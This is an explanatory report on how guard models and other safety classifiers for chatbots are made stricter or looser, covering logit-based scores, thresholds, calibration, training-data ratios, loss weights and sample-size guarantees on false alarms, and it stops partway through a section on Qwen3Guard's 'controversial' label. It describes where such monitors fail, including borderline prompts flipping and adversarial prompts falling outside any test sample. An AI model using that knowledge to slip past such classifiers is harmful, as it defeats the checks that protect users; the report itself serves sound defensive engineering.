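# Setting how strict a safety classifier is: trained labels versus adjusted thresholds

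## What a safety classifier returns and how it is judged

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text breaks a policy, such as a rule against helping with violence or theft. A company that runs a chatbot can use one classifier to check the user's message before the chatbot answers, and another to check the answer before the user sees it. If either finds a violation, the surrounding software rejects the request or withholds the reply. Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or instructed to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

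A guard model can err by missing unsafe content or by flagging harmless content. Making a given model stricter, meaning more likely to flag, generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Developers can set this balance in advance, through the training examples and the instructions that surround the text, and then take the model's written verdict as final. Or they can read a number from the finished model and choose afterwards how high it must be before the software blocks anything. Both methods start from the same quantities inside the model.

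### From a prompt to a verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a car door without the key, and the policy forbids help with theft. The question could come from a thief or from an owner who locked the keys inside.

Before a guard model receives a question, software inserts it into a prompt template, the fixed text that states the task, the policy and the required form of the answer. The *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models, lists the template's parts in order: an opening that gives the model the role of a policy expert, the user's message between special markers, the safety guideline, and a closing request to classify. In the sample code for *shieldgemma-2b*, the model must say whether the question violates the guideline, in an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". Other guard models use "unsafe" and "safe" instead.

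The model then computes a number, called a logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. The vocabulary is large. In *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, it has 152,064 entries. Only two of them matter here. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, point out that guard models of this kind do not directly output a probability for each class, so anyone who wants one has to derive it from the logits of the two answer tokens:

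$$\text{unsafe score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Here $z$ is a token's logit. The second form shows that the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the car-door question gets logits of 21.0 for "safe" and 20.6 for "unsafe" (invented figures), the gap is −0.4 and the unsafe score is about 0.40.

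The model can print its answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, in this case "safe". Alternatively, the software can compare the score of 0.40 with a threshold, the lowest score it treats as unsafe. The question passes at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks it without any change to the model.

Dividing by the combined probability of the two tokens discards that total. In the example, "safe" might have 57% of the probability over the whole vocabulary, "unsafe" 38% and everything else 5%. The score would also be 0.40 if the two labels had only 0.57% and 0.38%, but it would then mean little, because the model was about to write something else. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) therefore records the two labels' combined probability separately.

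### The threshold that nobody chose

With two answer tokens, greedy decoding prints "unsafe" exactly when that token has the larger logit, which by the formula above means the unsafe score exceeds 0.5. A label output is therefore also a thresholded score. The 0.5 threshold comes from printing the likelier token rather than from any judgement about how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be.

Any other threshold $\tau$ corresponds to a required gap between the logits:

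$$z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} \geq \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the required gap is zero. At 0.3 it is about −0.85, so the classifier can still return "unsafe" when that label scores up to 0.85 below "safe". At 0.9 it is about +2.2. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a platform that lets its users set the threshold, states the same rule and says that a lower threshold catches more borderline unsafe content, while a higher one filters out low-confidence detections.

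The equivalence holds only if there are exactly two possible answers and one of their tokens is the most probable token overall. With three answers, the most probable answer can have little more than a third of the probability. The strictness of a label-only classifier can still change, because training can move its scores above or below 0.5, so the mix of safe and unsafe training examples can act much like a threshold.

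### What current software hands back

The software around the model often determines whether a user sees the score. The any-guardrail library, from the software company Mozilla.ai, gives many safety classifiers a common interface. Its documentation page for *Llama Guard*, Meta's guard model, describes an output with only a label. The template lists 14 hazard categories, and the model generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. The library then looks for the word "unsafe" in the text and leaves the score field empty. In the page's benchmark table, the threshold column reads "native-valid", meaning the model's own verdict.

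The library's page on *ShieldGemma* describes the other design, in which the software turns the "Yes" and "No" logits at the final position into a violation probability. The *shield gemma* source code passes a text only if that probability is below an adjustable threshold. Google's own page, however, describes ShieldGemma's output as a text string that begins with "Yes" or "No". The same model therefore returns a label or a score depending on the code around it. This is also true of Llama Guard, since Liu and colleagues computed scores for three versions of it from the logits. For the image version, ShieldGemma 2, Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens as the output.

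A hosted service is more restrictive because the user gets only what the provider sends. According to Mozilla.ai's page on *OpenAI Moderation*, the service returns a score for each of 13 harm categories and a yes-or-no flag from OpenAI. The library rejects a text if OpenAI flagged it or if the highest category score exceeds the user's threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter, but raising it can never make the check more lenient than OpenAI's flag, because flagged texts are rejected whatever the threshold.

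Some answer formats also make thresholding harder. *OpenGuardrails* describes a guard model that writes a tag such as "Safety:" before its verdict. The first token is the same whatever the content, so its logits are useless for thresholding, and a threshold would have to use the logits at the later position where the verdict appears.

### What "deterministic" promises

A deterministic label is one produced by greedy decoding, so the same input should give the same verdict every time. The verdict can still be consistently wrong, and the label doesn't show the score behind it. Prompts with unsafe scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labeled "unsafe".

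Running a classifier twice on the same input may not give the same result, even with the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of token, set to 0. Evaluators commonly use this setting; *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, does so for its guard models "to ensure reproducibility". It removes the deliberate randomness, but computers round after each addition, so the order of additions still affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main problem to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch determines the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rerunning exactly the same batch gives exactly the same output, but users can't control how busy the server is, so their results can change for no visible reason.

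The shifts are usually small, so they mainly change the top token when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small language model when each sequence ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always where the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Running the sequences alone a second time, as a control, changed nothing. For a guard model with two answer tokens, a gap below 0.05 corresponds to a score between about 0.49 and 0.51.

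The width of that band depends on the number format. On a single graphics processor, the same researchers counted no flips in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in the 16-bit format fp16 and 320 in bf16, a coarser 16-bit format. In bf16, 99.9% of the shifts in the gap were no larger than 0.375, so scores from roughly 0.41 to 0.59 could flip. The car-door question, with a gap of −0.4, would fall just outside that range. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also reports different outputs from the two 16-bit formats on identical hardware.

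Some published effects are far larger, but most of them don't apply to a classifier that returns a one-word verdict. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that a reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the type and number of processors and the batch size. Accuracy varied this much because reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and one changed token early on alters everything after it.

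The closest study of classifiers themselves is *Same Text, Different Prediction*, in which Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and varied how they served them. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch shape flipped none of 226,104 labels. In bf16, the same change moved one prediction's probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points, but label changes still clustered where the leading classes were close. They also prove a guarantee which, for two classes, means that a verdict cannot flip unless the score moves at least as far as its distance from the boundary. This holds wherever the boundary is, so with a threshold of 0.9, verdicts flip more easily for scores near 0.9 than for scores near 0.5. Neither method of setting strictness is therefore inherently more repeatable.

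Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes more decisions than any of this. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) ran 2,400 decisions through two Cloudflare models that pick one answer from a fixed list. The table gives the share that changed.

| What changed | Share of decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Server restart, serving software, batch size or low-level code | 0–0.92% |
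| 8-bit weights | 0.88–2.12% |
| 4-bit weights | 3.50–5.79% |

On the smaller model, questions where the original's top probability was under 0.7 made up 16% of a larger set of 31,275 but accounted for at least 86% of the flips in every quantized version. Overall accuracy barely reflected the flips. One 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer questions right on that set, because 436 answers got worse and 430 got better. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found the same pattern in models that score the quality of answers, where 4-bit storage changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions.

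There is less direct evidence on guard models. *StepGuard* (2026) tested five of them three times each with greedy decoding, restarting the server each time, and found that accuracy and F1 had standard deviations below one point. But stable totals can hide offsetting changes, as they did with the 866 above. On the related question of chatbot refusals, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) put the rate of real flips from batching at about 0.16% after a manual check of candidates. Of 55 suspect cases, 22 flipped again on standard serving software, and none did when the software kept the order of additions constant. Kasa and colleagues found that such a fix raised delay to 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual level for large batches.

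Greedy decoding appears to give a repeatable verdict for nearly all prompts. The exceptions seem to be concentrated among borderline prompts, where the choice of strictness matters most. Quantizing a classifier changes enough verdicts that its developer should test the quantized copy as a new classifier.

### Counting the mistakes

Judging a verdict requires a set of items whose correct labels people already know. Four measures recur in the literature:

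- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are.

A classifier's operating point is its recall and false positive rate at a given strictness, so changing the strictness moves the operating point. Precision alone is easy to inflate. *TRACE* notes that a guard model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

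Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is more misleading. In the *StepGuard* tests, one model scored 71.1% accuracy on a benchmark of actions by AI agents. Its F1 was 0.0, meaning it caught essentially none of the unsafe actions and essentially all its correct verdicts were on safe ones.

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of unsafe items in the traffic or test set. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate is given 10,000 items.

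| | Half the items unsafe | 1% of the items unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 5,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe items flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Safe items | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Safe items flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. In the first, about one flag in twenty is a false alarm. In the second, more than five in six are, because 5% of a very large number of safe items swamps 90% of a very small number of unsafe ones. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the general formula is

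$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Restoring 94.7% precision at the 1% base rate, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.05%. A classifier can therefore look ready for use when half the test set is unsafe, even though most of its flags would be false alarms in traffic that is 1% unsafe.

The example assumes that the safe items in both columns are equally hard, but often they aren't. At the same strictness, Llama Guard has a false positive rate of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, according to Mozilla.ai's page. Both benchmarks test for overreaction to harmless prompts. A false positive rate describes a classifier on a particular kind of safe content, so a figure from one benchmark may not hold on another.

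### Two meanings of "calibrate"

People who work on classifiers use "calibration" in two senses. *StepGuard* uses it for balancing a model's accuracy on safe items against its accuracy on unsafe ones, which depends on how readily the model flags. Liu and colleagues use it for agreement between scores and frequencies. In this report, "calibration" has only the second sense, so about 80% of the items that a calibrated classifier scores 0.8 are unsafe. "Setting the strictness" means choosing how readily to flag.

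Moving a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes its recall, precision and false positive rate, but not its scores, so its calibration stays the same.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts items into bins by score, takes the difference in each bin between the average score and the share of items that are really unsafe, and averages those differences with each bin weighted by its size. Here is an invented set of 1,000 items:

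| Unsafe score | Items | Average score | Share really unsafe | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to 0.072, an ECE of 7.2%. The largest share, 0.030, comes from the top bin, where the scores average 0.96 but only 81% of the items are unsafe. A developer who set a threshold in that region expecting 4% false alarms would get 19%.

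A classifier can have a low ECE and still not be useful. One that gave every item the same score, equal to the base rate, would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish unsafe items from safe ones. Studies also define ECE differently. Liu and colleagues bin items by the model's confidence in whichever class it predicted, so an unsafe score of 0.2 counts as 0.8 confidence in "safe". This can hide errors that the version in the table would show. Suppose half the items score 0.8 and 70% of those are unsafe, while the other half score 0.2 and 10% of those are unsafe. Both scores are too high by 0.1, so the table's method gives an ECE of 10%. The confidence method puts all the items in one bin at 0.8, where the verdicts are right 70% of the time for one half and 90% for the other. The average accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero.

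Some product descriptions also call scores calibrated without reporting a measurement. Mozilla.ai's page describes the OpenAI service's category scores as "calibrated", while Liu and colleagues excluded such moderation services from their tests because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". A threshold can be set on a score between 0 and 1 whether or not it is calibrated, but interpreting the score as the probability that a text is unsafe requires measurements on labelled data.

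## What probability theory says about training ratios and thresholds

A threshold of 0.5 minimises harm only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. When they aren't, probability theory gives the threshold to use. It also predicts how the mix of safe and unsafe training examples moves a classifier's scores. Under ideal conditions, the two methods of setting strictness give identical verdicts, so they differ in practice only because some of those conditions don't hold.

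### The threshold that the costs imply

Let $p$ be the probability that an item is unsafe, $C_{fn}$ the cost of missing an unsafe item and $C_{fp}$ the cost of flagging a safe one. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $p\,C_{fn}$. Flagging is at least as cheap when

$$(1-p)\,C_{fp} \leq p\,C_{fn} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \geq \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

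This rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 0.1, so the classifier should flag many items that are probably harmless. Flagging ten items that each have a 0.1 probability of being harmful produces, on average, nine false alarms and prevents one miss, which is as bad as the nine false alarms combined. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

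Correct verdicts can have costs too, such as the time a reviewer spends on a correctly flagged prompt. Elkan shows that the costs of all four outcomes still reduce to a single threshold. But the costs may differ between items. In the card example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment is its amount, so the best threshold depends on that amount. Missing a request for nerve-agent instructions is presumably worse than missing an insult, so using one threshold for every harm category is a compromise.

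The rule also requires $p$ to be the real probability of harm in the traffic that the classifier will see. If the scores aren't calibrated, a developer can instead try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes this method, which only needs the scores to rank the items correctly.

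### What the training mix does to the scores

Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe". For a guard model with two answer tokens, this is the gap between the two logits. For a text $x$,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{unsafe})}{P(x\mid \text{safe})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

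The first term on the right measures how much more often the text appears among unsafe items than among safe ones. The last term depends only on the ratio of the two classes. If a developer changes only that ratio in the training data, the last term changes by the same amount for every text and the first term stays the same.

Going from a 1:1 ratio to 2:1 safe to unsafe subtracts ln 2, about 0.69, from every item's log-odds. The retrained model prints "unsafe" when its new log-odds are above zero, which means the old log-odds were above ln 2. That corresponds to odds of two to one, or a probability of 0.667. So the retrained model with its built-in cut-off of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as the balanced model with a threshold of 0.667. Other ratios work the same way:

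| Safe to unsafe examples | Change in every item's log-odds | Equivalent threshold on the balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 1:9 | +2.20 | 0.10 |
| 1:2 | +0.69 | 0.333 |
| 1:1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2:1 | −0.69 | 0.667 |
| 9:1 | −2.20 | 0.90 |

The question about opening a car door without the key has an invented score of 0.40. If that score came from a model trained on balanced data, retraining at a 1:2 ratio would raise it to about 0.57 and block the question. Lowering the threshold to 0.333 without retraining would also block it.

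According to Elkan, multiplying the number of safe examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ makes a threshold of 0.5 behave like a threshold of $p^*$. Ling and Sheng point out that this factor equals $C_{fp}/C_{fn}$, which is how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. A developer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm can therefore keep all the unsafe examples and a random ninth of the safe ones, with the threshold at 0.5, or keep every example and set the threshold to 0.1.

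That second option assumes that the training mix matches the traffic, which is often far from true. Suppose a model trained on a balanced set gives an item a score of 0.9, but only 1% of the traffic is unsafe. The score means odds of 9 to 1 in a balanced population. In the traffic, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to about 0.09, so the real probability of harm is 8.3%. Under the nine-to-one cost rule, the classifier should let this item pass. With base rate $\pi$, the threshold $\tau$ to apply to a balanced model's score satisfies

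$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fn}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

which here gives $\tau \approx 0.917$. Expensive misses push the threshold down and rare harm pushes it up, and in this example the rarity wins. A developer who applied the threshold of 0.1 directly to the balanced model's scores would be acting as if a miss were 891 times as bad as a false alarm.

Correcting for a known base rate doesn't require retraining. The method in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) adds the logarithm of each class's share of the target population to that class's logit and subtracts the logarithm of its share of the training set. Like the whole derivation, this assumes that the training set and the target population differ only in their proportions of safe and unsafe items, and not in the kinds of items within each class. Llama Guard's false positive rates on XSTest and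 OR-Bench are very different, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for safe prompts.

### Retraining also moves the scores away from the truth

Changing the training ratio can produce the same verdicts as moving the threshold, but it also changes the probabilities the model outputs. The retrained model gives the car-door question a probability of 0.57 and the balanced model gives it 0.40, and at most one of these can be correct. If the original training mix matched the traffic, changing the mix makes a calibrated model wrong by the same amount of log-odds on every item.

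Medical researchers have measured this because doctors use predicted risks directly. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression models on data in which the condition was rare, with and without balancing the classes. They used records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours and 24 simulated scenarios with 2,000 runs each. The table compares the overestimate they measured, in log-odds, with the shift that Bayes' rule predicts.

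| Data | Share of positive cases before balancing | Predicted shift | Measured overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | 1.44 | 1.32 to 1.50 |
| Simulation | 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |
| Simulation | 10% | 2.20 | 2.1 or more |
| Simulation | 1% | 4.60 | 4.5 or more |

The match is close, and the verdicts on the tumours were also consistent with the theory. With no balancing and a threshold of 0.5, the model caught about 30% of malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 4% of benign ones. Recall rose to between 69% and 75%, and the false positive rate to between 22% and 26%, with either balanced training data or a threshold of 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the unbalanced data. Balancing didn't make the models any better at distinguishing malignant tumours from benign ones.

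In the simulations, re-estimating the constant on the original, unbalanced data removed nearly all of the average bias. More flexible models are harder to correct. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) summarises simulations by Carriero and colleagues across several machine-learning algorithms, in which models trained without balancing always had equal or better calibration, and standard recalibration could not fully correct the balanced models. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) identified one reason, using models built from decision trees. The formula based on Bayes' rule corrected the scores when common examples had been deleted, but failed after SMOTE, which creates new rare examples by interpolating between real ones. These synthetic examples changed the features of the rare class as well as its frequency. Adding machine-written unsafe prompts to a guard model's training set probably has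 a similar effect, so subtracting a constant may not restore its scores.

Elkan advised training on the data as given and choosing the threshold afterwards. That advice was based partly on an analysis showing that changing the mix had little effect on decision trees and simple Bayesian classifiers, so it doesn't automatically apply to neural networks. The argument about biased scores does apply to them, but few people who rebalance data check for the bias. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) searched 71 empirical studies of resampling and found none that reported a calibration measure.

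### A threshold cannot change the ranking

Suppose a guard model gives three prompts these invented scores: 0.70 for a harmless poem about a burglary, 0.40 for a veiled request for a poison recipe, and 0.05 for a question about soup. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the poem but misses the poison request. A threshold of 0.3 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.8 blocks neither. No threshold can block the poison request and pass the poem, because a threshold flags every prompt that scores above it, and the poem scores higher than the poison request.

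Like moving the threshold, an ideal change in the training ratio doesn't reorder items, because it adds the same constant to every item's log-odds. Both methods move the classifier along its ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Neither changes the area under that curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Temperature scaling and contextual calibration, two common corrections to scores, also preserve the order of items when they apply the same correction to every prompt.

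Real retraining usually changes more than the training ratio. If the developer adds several hundred poems about crime with the label "safe", the model can learn to score such poems lower, which may reverse the ranking of the poem and the poison request. Correcting wrong labels can also change the ranking. Retraining can make the ranking worse, too. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, deleting common examples often lowered AUROC, especially with small training sets and rare conditions. Elkan's theorem also requires that deleting examples leave the distribution within their class unchanged. Dropping all the dull safe examples violates this condition and changes what the model learns to treat as safe.

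Thresholds are a partial exception when software sorts items into groups and gives each group its own threshold, which can in effect reorder items across groups. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on a detector that learns from safe text alone and flags whatever looks unusual. The detector groups a language model's internal activations into clusters. When the test data included two kinds of harmless text that were absent from training, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six language models. The researchers then rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, and AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. This suggests that the detector's output already contained most of the information needed to separate safe from unsafe text, but that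 a single threshold for all clusters couldn't use it.

Changing the threshold is enough only when the company still agrees with how the model ranks content and wants to draw the line elsewhere. Suppose the company decides to forbid medical advice, which it used to allow. The old model gives questions about dosages scores near zero, since they broke no rule when it was trained. A threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everything else as well. The old score estimates the probability of breaking the old policy, so the developer needs new training examples or new instructions to estimate the probability of breaking the new one.

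### Weights that wear off during training

A developer can multiply each unsafe example's training loss by a weight instead of deleting or copying examples. A weight of 2 is equivalent to including each unsafe example twice, so in theory it also adds ln 2 to the log-odds. Alibaba's developers reweighted training data this way for Qwen3Guard, so it matters whether the theory holds for neural networks.

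Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights may not have a lasting effect on a deep network's decisions. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images that the network labelled as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Agreement was 78% among models with the same weights and different random starting points, so changing the weights caused no more disagreement than changing the starting point.

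The explanation applies once a network fits every training example correctly. It can then keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. In simple linear models, training then converges to the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Counting an example twice doesn't move that boundary, because it depends on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect. Deleting examples can move the boundary because it can remove the ones nearest to it, and Byrd and Lipton found that deletion did change the predictions of fully trained networks.

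Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, falls off exponentially once an example is well classified. When they used a loss that falls off more slowly, the importance weights had an effect again, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with reweighted cross-entropy. They also note that constants added to the logits during training lose their effect in the same way unless the developer stops training early or penalises large network weights. A constant added after training can't lose its effect this way, though *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) cautions that how well it works depends on the quality and calibration of the finished model's logits.

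This is probably a smaller problem for guard models than the image results suggest. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so reweighting should still have some effect after a short fine-tuning run. The size of that effect is hard to predict because it depends on when training stops and on the penalty for large network weights, and the developer didn't choose either to set the strictness. The log-odds table above shows the intended effect of reweighting, but the developer has to measure the actual effect.

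### Rules for choosing the number

The cost rule requires calibrated probabilities and an agreed weight for each kind of error, and developers often have neither. Other rules choose the threshold directly from a set of labelled examples.

One common choice is the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. This minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate, which is equivalent to minimising expected cost only if $\pi\,C_{fn} = (1-\pi)\,C_{fp}$. Choosing the threshold this way therefore implies a cost ratio that depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe. The ratio is one to one if half the traffic is unsafe, but if only 1% is unsafe, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, which some developers may accept.

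A developer can also cap the false positive rate, for instance at 1%, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit. This suits a company that knows how many annoyed users it can tolerate. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, which means capping one kind of error and minimizing the other.

The most cautious rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier catches them all. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with the Youden rule on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, using three classifiers trained for the paper. The false positive rates below are calculated from the classifiers' precision and recall.

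| Classifier | Rule | Threshold | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Youden | 0.48 | 86% | 93.5% | 6% |
| BERT | Lowest harmful score | 0.13 | 100% | 62.9% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Youden | 0.37 | 85% | 77.3% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | Lowest harmful score | 0.15 | 100% | 54.6% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 100% | 97.1% | 3% |

On the two weaker models, catching the last 14 or 15 harmful texts meant flagging more than half of the harmless ones. On the strongest model, the two rules gave the same threshold. The choice of rule matters most when the model ranks texts poorly. The rule of catching every harmful text is also fragile, because a single harmless text mislabeled as harmful can lower the threshold.

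The perfect recall holds only for the 100 texts used to set the threshold. When the researchers ran the classifiers on their full set of 10,000 harmful texts, some texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below both thresholds for every model.

### How much a sample can guarantee

A threshold that keeps the false positive rate within a limit on a sample can exceed that limit on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each. On each set they picked the lowest threshold that kept the observed false positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% for about half of the classifiers. Cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, did no better. This happens because the procedure sets the observed rate as close to the limit as it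 can, so the true rate is above the limit about as often as below it.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says how large a safety margin a developer needs. Three mathematicians proved it in 1956 and Pascal Massart found its sharp constant in 1990, according to *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025). For $n$ safe examples drawn independently from the traffic, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed and true false positive rates differ at every threshold by no more than

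$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, a false positive rate measured on 1,000 safe examples has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, so a developer who observes a rate of 1% can guarantee only that the true rate is below 5.3%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, $n$, so cutting it by a factor of ten, to about 0.43 points, takes 100,000 examples. A margin of 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million.

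Part of this margin pays for covering every threshold at once, with the same allowance in the middle of the score range as at the extremes. Tong and colleagues give a tighter rule for one target. Sort the scores of $n$ safe examples that played no part in training, and use the $k$-th lowest as the threshold, flagging only scores above it. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds the target $\alpha$ is then at most

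$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

The developer takes the smallest $k$ for which this sum is no larger than the accepted risk. With 1,000 safe examples, a target of 5% and an accepted risk of 5%, the rule allows the classifier to flag 38 of the examples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin would allow only 7, so using the rule instead permits a much lower threshold and catches more harm with the same guarantee. At this accepted risk, the rule needs at least 59 safe examples to guarantee a target of 5%, 299 for 1%, and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends the rule to several classes ordered by severity and limits how often items are put in too mild a class.

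Both guarantees assume that the labels are right. If some unsafe items are labeled "safe", their high scores push the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the rule then becomes too conservative about false alarms, and gives a correction that lowers the threshold. Without this correction, the classifier misses more unsafe items than it has to in order to meet the false-alarm target.

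Even with perfect labels, a limit on false alarms guarantees nothing about how much harm a detector misses, as Chen and colleagues point out when they derive such a limit for their own detector. They compared several detectors on the activations of one language model, LLaMA3-8B, all with a false positive rate of 5%. Recall was 90.5% for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples, 45.7% for their simpler detector and 3.6% for the weakest alternative.

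A developer could apply the same mathematics to unsafe examples and limit the miss rate instead. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among 100 harmful examples, the developer can be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than about 3% of harmful items. On average it would miss about 1%, or roughly 98 of the other 9,900 texts in Kezins and colleagues' set, so the low scores they found there are expected. But the guarantee covers only harmful items drawn from the same source as the sample. People trying to get past a classifier choose their prompts to do so, and no sample collected beforehand represents those prompts.

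The limit on false alarms no longer holds when harmless traffic changes, for the same reason. Tong and colleagues say their method requires independent, identically distributed data, and a new product feature or group of users is enough to violate that requirement. In Chen and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar harmless text, the false positive rate before the cluster-by-cluster correction ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the language model. A larger sample of the old traffic would not have revealed this, because it would only make the estimate for that traffic more precise.

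## Experiments that change the training data

By Bayes' rule, a guard model trained on a larger share of safe examples should flag less. Qwen3Guard's developers used this effect to find borderline prompts, and their results show that the same boundary performs differently across benchmarks. Other experiments corrected or corrupted the training labels instead.

### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen, a team at Alibaba, published its method for training Qwen3Guard in October 2025. The models come in three sizes, and the training set contains 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the models can answer "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application. The developers derived this third label from disagreements between models:

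1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained two models with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, which made one model strict and the other loose.
3. Both models labelled the second half. Wherever their verdicts conflicted, the item became "controversial".
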